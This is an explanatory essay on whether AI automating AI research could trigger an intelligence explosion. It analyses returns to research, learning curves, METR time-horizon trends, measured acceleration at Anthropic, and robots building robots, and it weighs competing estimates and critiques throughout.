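AI researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, increasingly with AI's help. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could reinforce itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the extreme form of this an "intelligence explosion". *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic think automating AI research could trigger one. Whether it would depends largely on how much each doubling of research improves AI, which closely resembles a learning exponent.

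### How fast AI software improves

Software efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of computation yields. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, including training methods, model designs and data. Researchers usually measure efficiency by the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. If training to that level took 600 days with last year's methods and takes 100 days on the same chips with this year's, software efficiency has risen sixfold.

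Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the increase at about sixfold a year. They first needed a measure of capability that works over many years. Single benchmarks don't last long enough, because early models score close to zero on the hard ones and recent models score close to 100% on the easy ones. So they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using one equation:

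score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once puts every model on the same scale, even models that share no benchmark. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Comparing capability with the computation used in training shows how much less computation later models needed to reach the same capability.

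The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% ranges run from twofold to 50-fold a year across different families of models, and two other methods in the same study give central estimates of tenfold and 20-fold. A newsletter post from Epoch AI compares these figures with those from other studies, whose lowest central estimate is threefold. The post gives a guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

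The main problem is a lack of data, since companies often don't reveal how much computation they used. One common method is to compare models that reach the same capability with less and less computation, but there may be only a handful to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 244 million-fold. Other methods are based on the assumption that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. One critic calculated that this assumption could make an estimated rate of progress up to nine times too fast.

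Recent information from Anthropic suggests that software matters even more than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and that public estimates of this computation have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated the computation more for recent models than for older ones, they underestimated the growth of software efficiency.

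### Research effort as experience

Software can have a learning curve too, with cumulative research effort in place of cumulative production. Software efficiency is proportional to I^r, where I is cumulative research effort and r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when I doubles. The computation needed for a given capability is then proportional to I^(−r), which is Wright's law with r in place of b. An r of 1 corresponds to a learning rate of 50%.

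A high r doesn't make progress accelerate while people do the research. Chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research, yet progress was steady because denser chips did not directly add researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each year doubles too. Yearly research is therefore proportional to E, and so to I^r:

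dI/dt = K I^r

This is the equation for demand feedback with r in place of be, so progress again accelerates only when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. That is 35% longer when r is 0.7 and 21% shorter when r is 1.5. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

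| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Days until efficiency has risen 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 296 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | 100 |

At an r of 1.5, infinitely many doublings take a total of only 145 days, so the equation has a finite-time singularity. At 0.7, progress keeps slowing but still produces a 32-fold gain in ten months, which is very fast.

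The 30-day starting point is close to a guess in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and expected full automation to shorten the doubling time to perhaps a month or two because AI would suddenly add so many researchers. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years they could run many millions. The first copies might be inefficient, though. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

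This initial jump is separate from the feedback. Automation could make progress several times faster even if r were well below 1, and r would then determine whether the new pace rose or fell.

In practice companies would also keep buying chips, which has the same effect as outside growth in demand. If the computing power available for AI researchers doubled every year and r were 0.7, software efficiency would eventually grow at a steady rate of about fivefold a year. An r below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration unless growth in the supply of chips also accelerates.

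An r above 1 might not produce a singularity either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that each new AI system has to be built before it can start work on the next. A singularity is possible only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. If that time has a fixed minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table's last row, the tenth doubling would take less than four days. Training a new generation of AI can take months, so the equation would fail well before the tenth doubling unless training became much shorter too.

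### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the number of times cumulative research has doubled over the same period. If efficiency doubles every nine months and cumulative research doubles every year, r is 1.33. Forethought relies mainly on estimates from Epoch AI, which applied a more elaborate model to such data for several kinds of software.

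| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. The 5th to 95th percentile range of r for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4. A preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Forethought concluded that r is probably above 1, so AI progress could accelerate on fixed hardware after full automation.

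The range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and it leaves out some sources of error. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, whose average ability may have changed. It also measured how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support depends on how efficiently they run. Forethought replies that companies can use more efficient training to build more capable models, which should strengthen the feedback.

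Newer estimates of software progress would raise r. Calculations in this debate often use threefold yearly growth in efficiency, which is 1.6 doublings. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, so with the same growth in research, r would be about twice as high.

But some of that growth may not come from research. An experiment that Epoch AI describes compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 calculations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 calculations, far beyond the experiments, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. If the trend holds, a company that trains ever larger models with the same methods will seem to be improving its software.

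Nordhaus found the same problem in ordinary learning curves, where outside progress makes the learning exponent look too high. Suppose efficiency grows sixfold in a year, or 2.6 doublings, while cumulative research doubles, so the apparent r is 2.6. If larger training runs caused 1.6 of those doublings, the true r is 1.0, right at the threshold.

How much this matters depends on what has driven recent progress. Judging by Kaplan's account, larger training runs weren't the main cause, at least at Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved for a year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is a likelier explanation. Companies now filter their training data heavily and generate some of it with AI. If AI can keep improving the data, the feedback might continue without larger training runs, but nobody has measured r for work on data.

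### Harder ideas and scarce chips

A common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make this argument, according to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fit an economic model, which indicates that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

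The growing difficulty of finding ideas makes acceleration harder but doesn't rule it out, because r already accounts for it. Forethought imagines AI researchers that each write one paper a month. One researcher writes two papers in two months, which doubles efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, they take three months and progress slows, but if it needs only three, they take a month and a half and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

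The need for experiments is a more serious obstacle. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power are about equally important. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. On fixed chips, twice as many AI researchers produce only 41% more research, and the feedback equation becomes

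dI/dt = K I^(r/2)

This moves the threshold for r from 1 to 2. At an r of 1.4, the estimate for image recognition, each doubling of efficiency would take about 16% longer than the last, so progress would slow.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs double and the threshold returns to 1. This works if small experiments are enough. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that seem promising in small tests and then fail in large ones. Testing an idea at full size takes as much computing power as a leading model needs, and companies make leading models bigger as software improves. Kaplan stresses algorithmic progress, but he too calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

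Epoch AI's post concludes that these bottlenecks will probably be strong and that the evidence makes an explosion seem less likely than before. But it still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automation at about 15%.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

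Smith summarises four parts of the argument: data from OpenAI show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process; each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the one before; keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money; and there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating. In a later article, Naam also argued that large groups of AI agents achieve less together than many people believe. Nathan Lambert had reached a similar view in March. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that self-improvement is real but doesn't expect it to lead to a sudden takeoff.

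The claim about acceleration is the weakest of the four. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of AI capability. The best fit used separate straight lines for models that reason before answering and for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. This shows that progress sped up, but the same pattern appears when a faster-improving technology replaces a slower-improving one, so it doesn't require AI to be speeding up AI research.

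Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is harder to dispute, but it describes the current loop, in which people still do much of the research and so limit how much AI can speed it up. The loop could become stronger as AI takes over their remaining tasks, and Forethought's argument is about what happens once AI has taken over all of them. Naam's estimate is therefore more useful for predicting the near future than the effects of full automation.

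The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects full automation to arrive quickly. Smith reports that Patel argues AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. Mathematics is one example, and Patel thinks AI research is similar. The similarity is only partial, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing whether a training method works in a leading model can take an enormous amount.

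### Evidence from Anthropic

In the September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But people also use Claude for the work they lead themselves, so the real effect could be larger.

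METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure that effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

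METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes also contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may not have sped up as much.

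METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That conclusion bears directly on r, but it rests partly on the redacted evidence.

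Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI had clearly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Suppose software efficiency used to double twice a year and training computation once, for a total of three doublings. If the total rises to six and training computation still contributes one, software has to contribute five, or 2.5 times as many as before. Cotra models research output as proportional to the square root of labour, so 2.5 times the output requires about six times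 the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to account for ideas having become harder to find.

Anthropic's staff say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which seems to confirm this. But METR (2026) had warned in a May review that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. If the figure is right, it supports both sides, because AI is already doing much of the research work, but most of that work isn't leading to better models, as one would expect if chips for experiments are scarce.

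A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1, because research effort grows unusually fast while AI takes over a growing share of the work, and this speeds up progress whatever the value of r. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if r is low, the pace would level off or fall once AI did nearly all the research, unless the supply of chips grew faster.

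AI could also do a large and growing share of the research without progress accelerating. Naam suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace as research gets harder.

A direct test would need a measure of cumulative research effort by both people and AI. Researchers could then plot the learning curve for AI research and see whether it stays straight as AI takes over the work. Anthropic proposes measuring the share of AI research that AI performs and how laboratories divide their computing power. These measurements would provide part of the missing data.

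## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, the nonprofit that studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, also publishes a measure of what AI models can do on their own. This measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, and a doubling time about half as long as METR's figure from 20 months earlier. A time horizon isn't a cost, but it may still depend on some kind of accumulated experience. If so, a learning curve could explain why it now grows faster.

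### How METR measures a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the 228 tasks that METR used in early 2026. Most are software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to machine-learning projects that take an expert about eight hours or longer. METR hires software engineers to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program scores the results regardless of how long the AI took.

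As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The model's ability sets α, and β measures how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

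Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It completes 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, but 80% of 15-minute tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability would put the same model's horizon at 15 minutes.

The horizons are uncertain because people differ greatly in how fast they work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If METR gave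 the hardest tasks to its most skilled engineers, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

Equal growth in the horizon also doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the horizon's rapid growth in the years after GPT-4.

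### A shrinking doubling time

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found faster growth in 2024 and still faster growth in the first part of 2025. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* describes a January 2026 update that added new tasks. Kinniment and colleagues provide the most recent estimate.

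| Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019, as of March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| From 2023, as of January 2026 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| As of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These estimates overlap in time and come from different sets of tasks. The January update alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though the models studied hardly changed. The table therefore makes the acceleration look more precisely known than it is. However, Greenblatt's comparison of 2024 and 2025 used a single set of tasks and also showed faster growth.

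The older tasks had become too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

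METR's newer tasks are longer, and horizons measured on them aren't directly comparable with those measured on the older tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes in late 2025, and the best model's was 27 hours a year later. That is 2.3 doublings, or one about every five months. The estimate of 3.6 months is more reliable because this comparison mixes different tests.

### One step up or continuing acceleration

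On a logarithmic chart, the line for the time horizon may have bent upward once, to a faster exponential, or it may keep bending upward, which would make the growth superexponential. The same question remains open for information technology, even with its long records.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizon. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. It mainly compared the curves by their prediction error over the following six months.

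On the three measures that accelerated, separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models did best. The line for reasoning models was higher and steeper, so these models were progressing faster than the others, but at a steady rate. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on each measure, so the test couldn't show whether progress was steady or still accelerating.

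The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Companies have trained their models less for such conditions, which may explain the difference. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data on this measure from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

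A single increase in the growth rate could also explain most of the fall in doubling times shown in the table. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months for older models and every three and a half months for reasoning models. A line fitted to all models since 2023 would give a doubling time between the two, which would shrink as more reasoning models entered the data, even though each group's own doubling time stayed constant. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is close to what one such increase would produce.

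Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* covers a wider range of tests by combining many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the scale is roughly logarithmic, a constant number of points per year counts as steady progress. The highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026.

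In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169, so the gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier pace. A week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record. Two releases so close together are weak evidence of a lasting change. The scores also shift by a few points as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 rather than 169. It scores the model 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, so a high overall score doesn't necessarily mean an equally long horizon on METR's software tasks.

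### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Time horizons are measured on tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Much ordinary work has neither, and progress there seems to lag. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

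METR's November study also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgement, so a 27-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't mean a model can do 27 hours of research on its own.

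In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmark horizons and those in actual use, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models in September 2026, the benchmarks implied 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

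The estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability is probably too high. It was converted from scores on the Capabilities Index. METR's own tests in November gave up to 27 hours at 50% reliability, and the horizon at 80% is always shorter. But even a fifth of Naam's figure would be about 27 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work. Naam acknowledges in a reply to critics that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look less capable than it is.

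### Why growth might become superexponential

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially even if AI does little to speed up research. One of their arguments is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would not fall to one half at any length. Exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then.

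This assumes that such an AI will arrive, but the steady trend might equally suggest that it won't, at least with current methods. A far more capable AI also doesn't have to have an infinite time horizon. It might complete well-defined tasks that would take people thousands or millions of years, but still fail on longer ones.

A small improvement can also produce an infinite horizon. Suppose a model's success rate levels off at 49% for tasks longer than a day, so its horizon is less than a day. If the rate levels off at 51% instead, the horizon is infinite, although the model completes only two more of every hundred such tasks. The jump would come from METR's definition of a horizon, not from faster progress.

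A more practical argument is that each increase in task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks may require learning to plan a project, test it and recover from mistakes, while going from a week to ten weeks may mostly require using the same skills for longer. Employers make a similar assumption when they use a week-long trial to choose someone for a job that lasts years.

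But a trial that works for people may not work for AI. Models can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do, just as they do well on short intelligence tests without having the abilities that usually go with high scores in people. METR's data don't yet support the argument either. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling of task length. But the data include few tasks longer than a day, and the argument is mainly about tasks that take weeks or months.

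Superexponential growth could also come from AI speeding up AI research. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which makes this more plausible, but whether the effect keeps growing depends on how much progress additional research yields and on the supply of chips.

Small differences in how hard the next doubling of the horizon is can move a forecast by many years. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, includes a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. When a commenter set every doubling to be equally hard, the model's date for an "automated coder", an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming, moved to 2042. Equally hard doublings take longer in the model if investment in computation slows, because the model links the horizon to computation and software efficiency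 rather than directly to the date.

A simpler calculation shows how sensitive such forecasts are. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. After five doublings, the horizon would be about five months of full-time work, and after ten, about 14 years.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Horizon becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
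| 10% less time than the last | 15 months | 23 months | 36 months |
| 5% less time than the last | 16 months | 29 months | 72 months |
| The same time | 18 months | 36 months | Never |
| 5% more time than the last | 20 months | 45 months | Never |

After five doublings, the four cases differ by at most five months. METR's January update changed the estimated doubling time by a fifth, so differences of 5% per doubling are well within the uncertainty. Yet these differences determine whether the horizon becomes infinite in six years or never does.

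### An S-curve that had already turned

Growth could also slow down. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They used the 15 models that had led the field on release, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. Their fitted curve passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025, after which growth should have slowed.

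The S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues measured the error in the horizon itself, so the last few models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the result. Missing a two-hour horizon by 20% is an error of 24 minutes, while predicting ten minutes for a one-minute horizon is an error of only nine minutes, even though the prediction is ten times too high. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they wanted to offer a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

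Later models quickly ruled out this curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the best models in June 2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, so this curve's ceiling would be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out within days of the last model in the data, reached 4 hours and 49 minutes on the same version of METR's test. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the low end of the 95% interval was above the ceiling.

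Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. The curve for basic abilities passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was due to pass its midpoint in June 2026. They proved that a product of several S-curves, spaced evenly in time, can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. On this model, steady growth in the horizon would require a series of breakthroughs, much as progress in computing continued through a succession of faster technologies.

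This version is harder to test because it stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and a curve that flattens from July should end the year below that. METR's November figure of 27 hours is above both, though it comes from new tasks. So the expected slowdown had not appeared by November, but the idea that further growth depends on new breakthroughs could still be right.

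### Failed steps and training data

A 2026 forum post offers a simple explanation of why long tasks are harder, which also makes it possible to treat the time horizon as a learning curve. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the AI fails each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then (1 − p)^n. It falls to one half when

n ≈ 0.69 / p

The horizon is 34 steps at a failure rate of 2% and 69 steps at 1%. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the failure rate halves in the same time.

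In this model, a longer task is harder only because it has more steps. A step counts as failed only if the AI can't recover from the mistake. The model is too simple for some real tasks, because a long task may repeat the same easy step many times or allow several routes to the answer.

The post suggests that the failure rate, p, falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, D. If p is proportional to D^(−a), the horizon is proportional to D^a. This is Wright's law with the failure rate in place of cost and training data in place of cumulative production. If the data grow exponentially, so does the horizon, just as exponential growth in production leads to an exponential fall in cost.

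The post's rough figures allow a test of whether faster growth in training can explain the acceleration. By these figures, training computation grew about fourfold a year in normal times and perhaps tenfold during the recent expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models practise on tasks and learn from their scores. If relevant data grow in step with this computation, a horizon that grew 3.3-fold a year while data grew fourfold gives an exponent a of about 0.86. With the same exponent, tenfold growth in data would make the horizon grow 7.2-fold a year, doubling every 4.2 months. That would account for most of the fall in doubling time from seven months to METR's 3.6.

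The result depends on what counts as experience, as it does for other learning curves. Suppose better software makes each unit of computation six times as effective each year, and this gain counts as experience. Total experience then grew 24-fold a year before the expansion and 60-fold during it. The exponent drops to 0.37, and the predicted doubling time falls only to 5.4 months. Faster growth in training would explain less than a third of the acceleration.

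The post predicted that growth in the horizon would slow "quite soon", because companies can't increase computation for reinforcement learning tenfold a year for long. With an exponent of 0.86, the doubling time would return to seven months if computation went back to growing fourfold a year. If computation grew only through better chips, at about 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would be about two years. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, also predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation.

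No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* had reported at the start of the year. The slowdown may come later. But better methods and data can also keep lowering the failure rate when computation grows more slowly, and the post's forecast gave them little weight.

The model is better at explaining why progress is uneven. If practice on similar steps lowers the failure rate, training on programming and mathematics should help less with work where practice is scarce and answers are hard to check. METR's results on judgement tasks fit this prediction.

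### Scaling laws instead of production

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the amount of training data, the number of adjustable values in the model, and the computation used to train it. According to Novikov, the error falls as a power law in each of these inputs, with exponents that have stayed stable as the inputs grew by five to six orders of magnitude. He compares an engineer planning the next large language model to one using Wright's curve for aircraft, with tokens in place of planes.

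Scaling laws and industrial learning curves have similar formulas, but a scaling law depends on the inputs to a single model, while a learning curve depends on everything the industry has made so far. If a company trains ten identical models, none has a longer horizon than the first. If it instead trains one model on ten times as much data, that model should have a longer horizon, although the company has made only one.

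For this reason, one participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Model argued that learning curves apply to the cost of chips, and perhaps to the cost of serving tokens, while scaling laws govern time horizons. Learning curves would then affect the horizon only indirectly, by making training cheaper. Another participant expected the date to predict the horizon better than computation and software efficiency would, as it had for chips. On that view, the many forces that speed or slow progress roughly cancel out unless one of them grows very large.

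Novikov's model, in which a learner soon masters common situations but keeps failing in rare ones, also suggests a limit on how fast the horizon can grow with experience. If the frequency of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^(−(1 + s)), the failure rate is inversely proportional to experience raised to the power s/(1 + s). When s is 1, this exponent is one half, so cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as much experience. The exponent is always below 1, so cutting failures tenfold always takes more than ten times as much experience.

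Together with the step model, this means that the horizon must grow more slowly than experience. For the horizon to grow tenfold a year, useful training experience would have to grow more than tenfold. But Novikov's model leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what was learned in some situations to unfamiliar ones. An AI that generalises well could extend its horizon faster than this limit allows, without having practised every kind of step.

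## Robots that build robots

Learning curves are usually used to explain past progress, but *The industrial explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025), published by Forethought, uses them to predict an acceleration that hasn't started. Hadshar and Davidson start with AI that can do any cognitive work as well as the best people, and consider how fast it could then expand the physical economy.

Hadshar and Davidson expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, advising each one from moment to moment and planning whole factories. They guess that workers would become about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise output roughly tenfold, but only once. In the second stage, where the learning curve matters most, robots replace manual workers, including those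 who build robots. The whole system of factories, mines and machines then copies itself, though no single robot does. In the third stage, the machines shrink towards the scale of molecules, because small things take less time to build.

### Why almost any learning is enough

Let N be the stock of robots, together with the factories and other equipment they need. Suppose that the whole stock works at making more of itself, and that nothing wears out. The number of robots made each year is then proportional to N divided by the unit cost. By Wright's law the unit cost is proportional to N^(−b), so

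dN/dt = K N^(1 + b)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is above 1, which means that any b above 0 is enough.

With ordinary customers, growth is faster than exponential only if b times the demand elasticity exceeds 1. A fixed budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, since it buys twice as many robots when the price halves. Production would then be proportional to N^b, far below the threshold at typical learning rates. But the robots' own work pays for the next robots, so the budget can double when the number of robots doubles. Growth would be exponential even without learning, and any fall in cost makes it faster than exponential. AI that improves software on a fixed stock of chips lacks this advantage. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also consider the case for self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software.

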